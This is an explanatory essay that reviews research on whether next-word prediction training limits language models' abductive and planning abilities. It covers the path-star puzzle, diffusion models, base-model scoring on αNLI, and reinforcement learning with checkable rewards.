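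One possible reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theorem's ideal speakers do. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them, compared with at most about 0.001 per cent for the ideal speakers. Many of these sentences were repetitions, and about a third were summaries or conclusions. For instance, a reviewer complains that the oysters were watery and tasted of salt, then adds that they were disappointing.

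The reversal weakens the result, because without labelled examples nobody would have known which way to read the scores. For sentences with "and" and "or", the original direction worked better. Still, on the general collections, models that predicted text more accurately also gave clearer scores, and one model's scores improved during training. This suggests that next-word prediction teaches models something about how the meanings of sentences are related. But entailment is deductive, and the 2019 entailment model did little better than guessing on αNLI, which tests abduction.

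### Tracking a cause and stating it

The Mess3 transformer can output only A, B or C, so it can't report which hidden state it has inferred. Shai and colleagues knew the correct beliefs and used them to fit the readout, so the translation into "probably the first state" came from them. A language model has words for causes, but it still has to learn to connect what it has inferred with a sentence about it. It can learn this from text in which writers say why something happened. Without such text, it might use the likely presence of a burglar to predict "police" and never mention a burglar. Similarly, the GPT-2 model that Hu and colleagues trained could recognise a good middle for a story but seldom wrote one.

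The Mess3 transformer also never had to generate a new cause. The same three states produced all of its millions of training sequences, from which it could learn their effects. Tracking those states resembles selecting from candidates fixed in advance. A model whose training text never mentioned burglars would have to generate the idea of a burglar before it could assign that explanation a probability.

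## A path-finding puzzle that next-word training fails to teach

The Mess3 transformer learned to track a hidden state even though it was trained only to predict the next letter. Bachmann and Nagarajan used the same kind of training on a path-finding puzzle that most people could solve in under a minute, but their models did no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the puzzle partly because they found the familiar argument about accumulating errors incomplete. That argument concerns a model that has learned to predict well but makes mistakes while writing, which checking and backtracking might fix. Checking helps much less if the model never learned to predict the right word. The researchers wanted to know whether next-word training could fail in this way even with plenty of examples.

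### A star with numbered points

The puzzle is a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several branches leading out from a centre. A small star with two branches might look like this:

> 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
> 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The model gets the links in random order (9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 1→8, 7→3, 5→1), then the start, 7, and the goal, 4. It has to write the path 7, 3, 9, 4. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to learn a method for finding the path.

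The easy method is to work backwards. Only one link leads to 4, and it comes from 9. Only one leads to 9, and it comes from 3, which is next to the centre. But the model has to write 3 before 9 and 4, so it must trace the whole path back before it writes its first step.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier numbers while it learns to predict the next one. It can predict 9 by looking up the link that starts with 3, and 4 by looking up the link that starts with 9, without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

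Lookup is simple, so a model learns it early, after which the later numbers add almost nothing to the loss. In the two-branch star, a model that guesses the branch and looks up the rest has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the first step and zero after that. A model that solved the puzzle would have a loss of zero throughout. The next-word loss therefore still favours solving the puzzle, but the only remaining training signal for doing so comes from the first number.

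### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a larger GPT-2 that had already learned from ordinary text, and Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. For each shape of star they used 200,000 training puzzles and tested the models on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2, with the centre included in the length of a branch:

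| Branches × length | Guessing | Normal training | Follows a given branch | Path written backwards | All numbers predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 × 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With normal training, GPT-2 solved about one in *d* puzzles with *d* branches, and the other two models did about the same or worse. Longer training didn't help, even when the researchers trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the puzzles.

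The researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step to test whether they relied on lookup. The models almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the star with 20 branches, where they had trouble fitting even the training puzzles. Errors didn't accumulate much. When given the correct first step, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 numbers with hardly any mistakes.

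All three models found the puzzle easy when they wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. The exception was that the two trained from scratch still failed with 20 branches. The models could therefore learn each backward step if they could write it down.

The last column shows results when the researchers replaced the path in the model's input with dummy symbols. The model then had no earlier number to look up and had to predict every number from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 solved three of the five shapes in the table and learned the numbers nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. The small transformer solved only the smallest star, and Mamba solved none.

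The first step is hard to learn from its own label alone, even when the model can't use lookup. When Bachmann and Nagarajan deleted the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 to predict only the first step, it still scored 50.2 per cent with two branches and 18.9 per cent with five, about what guessing would give. Lookup does harm by leaving the model with nothing but that label to learn from.

### No credit for half an answer

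Bachmann and Nagarajan's Proposition 3 gives a reason for the difficulty. Suppose that a task takes *l* operations in a row and that the model has to pick each one from a set *C* of candidates. In the star, a candidate might be "find this number in the list and take the one just before it", or the one two or three places before it. Suppose also that a mistake in any operation completely changes the opening of the answer. If training gives feedback only on that opening, the time needed to learn the task grows at least as fast as

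$$|C|^{\,l}$$

With 10 candidates for each of three backward steps, there are 1,000 combinations. A branch of 20 numbers requires 18 steps, which gives 10¹⁸ combinations. Training normally works by small improvements, but here a model with two of the three steps right does no better than a model with none right, so it has to find the whole combination at once.

The proposition applies only if the model has not practised the steps before, the path is not short, and there are too few training puzzles for the model to memorise every arrangement of links. The model must also have no tendency to repeat the same operation. With that tendency, it would have only 10 possibilities to try in the star, because every backward step is the same.

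Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge these exceptions and describe their overall argument as conceptual and empirical, not a formal proof. The proposition fits poorly with the short branches in their own experiment, because a branch of five numbers takes only three backward steps, and a search that small should be manageable unless the set of candidates is very large. Their experiments therefore support the claim that this puzzle is hard to learn better than the proposition does.

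### Versions that models can learn

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduces the failure with two million training puzzles. It also proves that some GPT-style transformer can solve the puzzle, so the obstacle is learning to solve it.

Shuffling the list caused part of the trouble. GPT-style models solved the puzzle in every run, with two to five branches, when the links of each branch stayed together in order and the start and goal came first. A model that could read the list in both directions, as BERT does, learned even the shuffled version in at least 10 of 11 runs for each number of branches, provided it had enough layers and its training data paired each star with more than one goal. A GPT-style model can only pass information forwards through the list, which makes it harder to join links that appear in the wrong order.

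In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), GPT-style models learned to solve small shuffled stars after any of several changes to their training. One change made some of the earlier numbers in the path missing or wrong, so the models couldn't rely on lookup. Another mixed branches of different lengths. In a third, the prompt gave a random number from the branch instead of always giving the last one.

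The benefit of the third change is the easiest to explain. In the small star above, if the prompt names 3, the model can give the first step immediately. If it names 9, the model has to go back one link, and if it names 4, two links. The model can master the easy cases and build on them, which is the partial credit that the original puzzle lacks. The model learns to solve this version even though lookup still works.

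None of the changes worked well on larger stars, and results depended on details that have little to do with planning. When Frydenlund restored the original set-up, which used a fixed set of puzzles and put the start and goal after the list, naming a random number worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write out the first and last number of every branch in a fixed order. This requires following links but not choosing a branch, yet only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The hard part seems to be piecing together a branch from a jumbled list without writing down the steps in between.

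### From stars to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories have the same problem. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends fighting an evil king. Bob turns on Alex, fails to defeat him, and reveals while dying that he was a double agent who had to attack but lost on purpose. A writer must decide on Bob's secret before writing the betrayal. But a model in training has already seen the betrayal and the confession when it gets to the resolution, so it can predict the resolution by simple deduction and learns little about how to prepare for it. They expect such a model to invent arbitrary twists and then force contrived endings onto them. They say this is hard to test, and it is unclear to them whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation.

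Frydenlund rejects the conjecture, or at least thinks it applies very narrowly, because such small changes make the puzzle learnable.

The puzzle resembles abduction in one respect, because in both the model has to find what connects a starting point to a goal. Jenny's morning corresponds to the centre of the star, and the mess corresponds to the goal. In the explanation "A burglar broke in", choosing the word "burglar" is most of the inference, and "broke in" is easy to predict once teacher forcing has supplied that word.

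But a model can learn to predict "burglar" gradually. If it has only a vague association between burglars and untidy houses, and raises the probability of "burglar" from 0.01 to 0.05, its loss on that word falls by 1.61. A vague association doesn't help when the model has to predict arbitrary numbers. Ordinary text also contains causes at every distance from their effects, from "the glass fell and broke" to a secret that comes out after 300 pages, so it is much more like Frydenlund's mixed lengths than 200,000 stars of one shape. The GPT-2 fine-tuned in 2020 was poor at αNLG, but it did learn from teacher forcing to make some use of both the beginning and the end of a story.

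There is some evidence that ordinary language models plan a little way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming words in a model's written reasoning from the model's internal activity at a single point. The right word was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell after that. Predictions stayed accurate further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Even the short-range result may overstate how much models plan, since a word two positions ahead is often easy to guess from the text so far.

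### Writing a riddle and solving one

Next-word training can also be inefficient without failing outright. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made it up presumably thought of "sneakers" first and then noticed its connection to both shoes and spies, although the word comes last in the riddle.

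In their simplest task, "parents" such as sneakers each have several "children", such as shoes and spies. The model trains on triples in the order child, child, parent and then has to produce valid new ones. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the parent is easy to predict because it is what the two children have in common, so training doesn't push the model to choose a parent in advance. The model instead has to learn which children go together. With 100 parents of 20 children each, it could learn 2,000 parent-child links, but next-word training pushes it to learn nearly 40,000 ordered pairs of children.

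Nagarajan and colleagues used four tasks of this general kind and counted how many of a model's outputs were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Training a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma to predict several symbols at once raised the score on all four, by nearly five times in the tasks about finding connections. The next-word models scored lower mostly because they repeated their training examples. They expect the gap to shrink with more data.

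This result is weaker than the star's, and it is less relevant to abduction than it first appears. Next-word training makes it easy for a model to learn to name the parent of two children it is shown, which means finding what connects two observations. The model is slower to learn how to invent two observations with a hidden connection. The double-agent story has the same asymmetry. If the conjecture is right, next-word training should make models worse at writing mysteries, but not necessarily at solving them.

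Nagarajan and colleagues also tested models on writing news summaries, a task closer to ordinary writing. The larger GPT-2 models wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality when trained to predict several words at once. The effect appeared in one collection of news stories but not consistently in the other.

### First words that are too costly to compute

The star puzzle has a solution that takes little computation, but training can miss it. If standard conjectures about computation are right, some other texts have no such solution, including the logic puzzles that Lin and colleagues studied. They also constructed texts for which no model of reasonable size could estimate every next-symbol probability to within any fixed factor, even 1,000.

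*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result about using a quick test to filter the texts a quick next-word model produces. For some models and tests, no quick next-word model can produce exactly the texts that pass. An αNLG story is restricted in this way because it must end with the mess, but nothing suggests that everyday stories are among the hard cases.

Cao and Vempala (2025) give a simpler example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*: "The prime factors of 49990139543 are …" A writer can produce such sentences by choosing two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. A model continuing the sentence must factor the product, which is thought to be infeasible if the primes are large enough. As with the riddle, the text presents the information in a different order from the one in which the writer produced it.

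Hidden notes remove the difficulty for a model that writes its own puzzles. Lin and colleagues show that a next-word model becomes more powerful if it can write private text before the visible text. It could, for example, choose a solution in its notes and then write a puzzle to fit. Notes that come after the visible text do not add this power. A model that is given someone else's puzzle still has to find the solution.

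Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more favourable to next-word prediction. Imagine a program that reads *k* words at a time and tries to tell a model's text from real text. If it flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin of α, then some adjustment to the model would lower its average next-word loss by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

With a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 words, that is 0.00025 per word. So if even a slightly larger network can't lower the loss, no checking program below a certain size can find a noticeable flaw. This applies to flaws in logic as well as grammar, provided a small program can detect them.

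The theorem doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' result, because it is about recurrent networks, which read text through a running memory, and it allows the amount of computation to grow exponentially with *k*. More importantly, it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, averaged over all texts of the kind in question and not only the training examples. The star models did not reach that loss, although a better network existed. On most shapes they fitted their training puzzles perfectly, apparently by memorising the first steps, but they did no better than chance on the first step of new puzzles. In Frydenlund's later experiments the puzzles were new throughout training, which ruled out memorising. Models trained in the normal way still did no better than chance, although a better network existed there too.

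### Training on more than the next word

Other training objectives can provide more signal for the model to learn from. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studies a small star with two branches, each running from the centre through a middle point to an end. The model learns to predict the middle point and the end together. Predicting the end is easy because it is already in the prompt, and the trained network finds the middle point by working back from it. A larger transformer showed the same pattern of attention on stars with five branches of length five.

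Teoh and colleagues found, however, that predicting several words at once made models trained on stories noticeably worse at predicting the immediate next word. Their own method, which trains a model to predict its next internal state, solved close to 100 per cent of the puzzles for every star shape they tested.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train a model to look ahead before it chooses the next word. At selected points, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps, and training compares the results with the next several words. The method did substantially better than ordinary next-word training on mazes, Sudoku and a set of logic questions. It changes what the model learns, unlike DeLorean, which also revised a draft before settling on words but affected only how an already trained model writes.

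Infilling stays closer to ordinary training. It moves the middle of a text to the end, so the model reads the beginning and the ending and then predicts the middle one word at a time. Fine-tuning on ART arranges stories the same way, so infilling gives a model practice at using an ending to work out what came before. It wouldn't obviously help with the star, where the prompt already includes the goal. In three of Nagarajan and colleagues' four tasks, no order of symbols is easier to learn than any other, so rearranging the text can't help with those either.

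The order of the training text also affects how models store facts. A model trained on many statements that a certain singer's mother is Ann Smith may be unable to name Ann Smith's child. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One remedy is to train on reversed or rearranged copies of the text as well, so that the model learns both directions. The curse could hamper abduction if texts mentioned a cause only before its effects, but writers mention burglaries and ransacked houses in both orders. The curse matters much less for facts in the prompt, which the model can use in either direction.

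Diffusion language models do not generate words in a fixed order. In the common version, training hides randomly chosen words in a text, from a few to nearly all of them, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with every word hidden and fills them in over several rounds, starting with those that are easiest to predict.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, compared diffusion with next-word training on a path puzzle that has one wrong turn. They made the puzzle symmetrical so that writing the path backwards would not solve it. With 50,000 examples, a next-word model with six million parameters chose correctly only when it had to look ahead by at most one point. Beyond that, its accuracy was close to chance. A diffusion model of the same size was right at every distance. More data helped the next-word model, but the amount it needed grew exponentially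 with the distance.

The gap was also large on harder puzzles. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17. An improved diffusion model solved 91.5 per cent of these problems, and a next-word model solved 45.8 per cent. On Sudoku, the diffusion model scored 100 per cent and the next-word model 20.7 per cent.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) suggests that such models, which can fill in words in any order, solve the original star by starting at the goal, because the path from there to the centre has no junctions. In one version of the study's task, the model must give only the first step, so it can't use the rest of the path as working notes. The advantage of working backwards may not carry over to explaining everyday events, because Jenny's story has nothing like a chain of links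 with only one way back, and a single sentence leaves little room for working notes.

Ye and colleagues also trained larger next-word models on the same 50,000 examples. Models with 85 million, 303 million and 1.5 billion parameters still failed at some distances. LLaMA 7B, which had already been trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of ordinary text, solved the puzzle at every distance after fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the earlier training, but it shows that a next-word model can learn to look ahead from the same examples on which smaller ones failed.

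## The same kind of model before and after post-training

The models that match people on αNLI have also been through post-training, so their scores can't show which stage of training is responsible. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is more informative.

When Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they warned that models of its kind might eventually reach the limits of next-word prediction as a training objective. One of their complaints was that the next-word loss gives every word the same weight.

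### Base models on αNLI

Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, tested several models on αNLI without training them on the task. They put each explanation between the beginning and the ending, had the model score the resulting text, and took the explanation with the higher score as its answer. GPT-Neo, a next-word model from 2021, was right 57.5 per cent of the time. BART, which learned by restoring damaged text, scored 51.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. GPT-3 reached 67.5 per cent, almost as good as BERT after fine-tuning. But OpenAI had already trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so only GPT-Neo's score comes from a true base model.

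A score of 57.5 per cent is weak evidence that next-word prediction teaches little about explanation, because such scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. When Zhao and colleagues put a written prompt in front of the text, GPT-3's accuracy dropped from 67.5 to 49.2 per cent. The prompt can't have removed anything the model had learned, so the lower score clearly understates what it had learned, and the higher one may too.

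The probability of a sentence is a poor measure of how plausible an event is, because people can describe the same event in many ways. "A burglar broke in", "Thieves got in" and "Someone had burgled the house" each get only part of the probability of a burglary. A sentence about a less likely event can therefore get a higher probability if there is one standard way to describe that event.

An explanation's length also affects its score. Suppose one explanation has five words and the other eleven, and the model gives each extra word a probability of 0.2 on average. The six extra words multiply the probability of the story by 0.2⁶, or about 0.00006. The longer explanation then scores higher only if it makes the rest of the story more than 15,000 times as probable. Partial scoring would avoid this penalty, but only by ignoring how likely the explanation was to begin with.

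Zhao and colleagues found signs of such biases in a version of BART that they had trained further on the stories. In one story, the narrator goes to the park and ends by saying "I love going to the park!" The model slightly preferred the explanation "We were rained on!" to one about meeting a golden retriever puppy that played with them. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards shorter explanations.

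The researchers then changed BART's training to penalise the model for treating the candidate explanations as equally good, which it had been doing almost everywhere. The model still saw the stories and candidates without labels showing which explanations were right. Accuracy rose from 57.4 to 71.6 per cent, and the puppy explanation's share of the probability rose from 46.5 to 96.1 per cent. Since the training didn't identify the right answers, the model probably had much of the relevant knowledge already and the usual scoring had hidden it. BART isn't a pure next-word model, though, so this is only indirect evidence about GPT-Neo.

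Asking a base model a question without worked examples can also make it look worse than it is. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical responses to such prompts. A base model may continue a question with another question, since lists of questions are common in text. A fairer test would give a large, recent base model several solved αNLI questions followed by an unsolved one, and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the answer. The wording and length of the explanations would then no longer directly affect the score.

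### When the right answer is improbable text

The probability of a text can also affect what a model writes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) studied this with tasks such as rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "slay" into "fynl". Language models decode rot-13 more accurately when the answer is probable text, even though there is only one correct answer either way. The paper traces such weaknesses to the problem that the models learned to solve, which includes the training task, the training text and the design of the network. It also calls it remarkable that next-word predictors can do rot-13 at all.

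Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is unsure about the second letter of "fynl", and its decoding favours "slay" over "stay" by 4 to 1. If "stay" is ten times as common in that sort of sentence, the combined odds favour "stay" by 10 to 4. A model that decoded each letter with certainty would not make this mistake, however strongly it preferred common words. Post-training could therefore make the errors much rarer by improving the decoding, without removing the preference.

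Preferring probable explanations is partly right in abduction, because burglars are a more likely cause of a messy house than meteorites. But this preference does harm in cases like Cameron and the sushi.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers is the kind of post-training most directly aimed at improving reasoning. It needs problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums with known results or code that must pass tests.

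The model first writes several complete attempts at a problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt out of four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the words in the right attempt and lowers that of the words in the wrong ones. It then repeats with new attempts from the changed model.

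Unlike teacher forcing, this trains the model on its own text, including bad starts. The reward depends on the whole answer, so a model can't earn it by predicting the easy words and guessing the important one. But the reward doesn't show which words made the attempt succeed, and a sound argument with a slip at the end gets zero, the same as nonsense.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model also learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average and makes eight attempts at a time, fewer than one group in 100 will contain a success. The first step of the star puzzle was hard to learn for a similar reason.

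### Adding reasoning or bringing it out

To find out whether this training teaches a model anything new, Yue and colleagues compared models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In an invented example, a base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

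Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

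With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the models' reasoning for the hardest school-level problems they had solved. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it.

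*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller effect for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's best answers more frequent, sampling from the base model in a way that strongly favours its most probable answers should produce the same gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning had raised the score of a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Sampling this way produced no consistent gain on these problems, although it helped on an easier test.

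They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred next word wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions affected only about 4 per cent of positions, yet they raised the score to 18.4 per cent, achieving 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2 per cent. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

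This result supports parts of both views. The base model produced 96 per cent of the words, so it must have encoded a good deal of mathematics. But the trained model had to supply the decisive words. When the researchers used the base model's first choice at those positions instead, the score was only 14.7 per cent. Each word from the trained model also changed what came next, and the answers became nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones.

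To extend what models could solve, Cai and colleagues trained them on a teacher's worked solutions to problems that gave reinforcement learning few or no correct answers to reward. Each of three rounds used 20 problems that a model had solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning. On average, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning could solve problems its base model could not.

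In both cases the new ability seems to have come from better text. Training on worked solutions uses the next-word loss, so these experiments count against the idea that this loss can't teach new reasoning. They better fit the view that ordinary text contains too few good examples of such reasoning. However, the teacher may have been trained with reinforcement learning, in which case rewards contributed indirectly.

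Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is not much use if the model can't tell which attempt is right. Base models that do this have an ability they seldom use, which is the milder of the two complaints about next-word prediction. The evidence in this dispute comes mostly from mathematics and code, and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle what much longer reinforcement learning does to the far larger models of late 2026.

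### Rewards for explaining

Few researchers have applied reinforcement learning to abduction. Salimi and colleagues found in their survey that most training for abduction still teaches models to imitate reference explanations. They call the probability of an explanation only a weak guide to its quality, since a good explanation also has to account for the facts and rule out competing explanations. A reward could in principle measure both directly.

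In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they controlled everything the model saw before and after post-training. A program generated stories about people who own, hold and pass on objects. In a deduction problem, the model follows the events to work out an outcome, such as who ends up with Alice's red ball. In an abduction problem, the model has to recover a missing event or starting fact from the information about the ball before and after it.

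They trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on 3.2 million of these worlds, using only short chains of events and few distractions. Then they applied reinforcement learning with 15 selections of easier and harder problems. Each selection contained 220,000 tasks, 60,000 of them abductive.

For deduction and two other kinds of reasoning, about 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement carried over to difficulty levels that the reinforcement learning had not covered. For abduction, none of it carried over, and on average the model solved fewer of those problems than it had before reinforcement learning, even with 128 attempts at each. The fall was statistically significant for six of the ten selections tested.

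The same experiment also gives some evidence that training with rewards can teach a model something new. Across all levels, abductive scores with 128 attempts changed by about as much as scores with one attempt, so where the model improved, it was not just producing its most likely answers more often. This small model had been trained only on easy problems before reinforcement learning, which left it more to learn than the base models in the mathematics studies. Zhu and colleagues ran each selection only once, so small differences between selections mean little.

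Abduction was also much harder than deduction for general-purpose models. After three worked examples, GPT-5.4 solved 82.7 per cent of the deduction problems and 26.5 per cent of the abduction problems. Zhu and colleagues suspect that post-training has concentrated on forward reasoning, as in mathematics and code. But their marking requires every step of the written solution to match the official one, and GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at supplying the single missing fact in AbductionRules. The low score therefore reflects the long chains of reasoning, the distractions and the strict marking as well as the direction of the inference.

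Rewarding models for abduction can help them with everyday stories. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 2,400 problems that involved choosing or producing explanations, and tested them on other datasets, including ART. All four had already had some post-training, so the comparison doesn't start from base models. The table shows accuracy on ART for the two models they studied most closely.

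| Extra training | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.25% | 70.25% |
| Rewards on general reasoning problems | 64.50% | 69.25% |
| Imitating written solutions to abductive problems | 66.75% | 72.00% |
| Rewards for right answers to abductive problems | 71.75% | 73.50% |
| The same, with rewards for the reasoning | 72.25% | 78.50% |

In the last row, a right answer earned only a third of the reward. Another third depended on how many of the observed details the reasoning addressed, and the rest on whether it went from the evidence to an explanation instead of assuming an explanation and then justifying it. A language model judged the last two parts.

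General reasoning practice did not improve performance on ART, which suggests that the gains came from practising explanation and not just from longer reasoning. Training with rewards also worked better than training by imitation. This is some evidence against next-word training, but the solutions in the imitation data were synthetic, and solutions from a better teacher might have narrowed the gap. The training data also partly resembled ART, because the task in one of the sets is to choose the likelier of two causes of an everyday event.

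The largest gain in the study, from 26.4 to 57.2 per cent on a set of murder mysteries, is less impressive than it sounds because each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The model that scored 26.4 per cent probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Salimi and colleagues also measured how many different explanations appeared in the DeepSeek model's written reasoning. Rewarding only right answers lowered the average slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16, much as reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of solutions in mathematics. Adding the rewards for reasoning raised it to 1.53. The same kind of automatic judge produced both the rewards and these measurements, so people would need to confirm that the reasoning had improved.

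### When writing out the reasoning helps

Post-trained models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't help with every kind of abduction. In AbductionBench, it brought large gains on some tasks and losses on others:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR: find a missing fact | Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| NeuLR: find a missing fact | Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 64.0% |
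| ProofWriter: list missing facts | Gemma 4 E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| ProofWriter: list missing facts | Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| MedCaseReasoning: diagnose a patient | Qwen 3.5 4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| UNcommonsense: explain a strange outcome | Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| UNcommonsense: explain a strange outcome | Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| UniADILR: supply a hypothesis | Gemma 4 E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

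Seven of the eight models improved on NeuLR, while none improved on UNcommonsense. Salimi and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps when a model derives the explanation by linking facts, and often hurts when it comes up with a hypothesis freely. The gains on derivations make sense because each written step gives the model something to build on. GPT-2 benefited in the same way when it wrote the path through the star backwards.

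The losses are harder to interpret. On UNcommonsense, a model that reasons for longer may produce a more unusual explanation, which could be good and still not match the reference. The drop on UniADILR, from 40.0 to 2.7 per cent, is weak evidence of free invention, because the test accepts only exact matches and a small change in the form of the answer could sharply lower the score. As on ART, the small Qwen models' chain-of-thought scores, including the 68.0 per cent on NeuLR, may be inflated.

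Salimi and colleagues examined three models and found that accuracy was highest with short reasoning chains and fell as the chains grew. For two of the models, it fell below their accuracy when answering directly. The reason may again be that hard questions lead to both longer chains and more wrong answers.

These results can't show how a base model would do if it reasoned before answering, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with "Alright" gives a hint. That one word recovered about a third of the benefit of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, so the base model could already reason somewhat better than it usually did. Researchers could test this on ART by giving a base model the opening words of a careful explanation and letting it write the rest.
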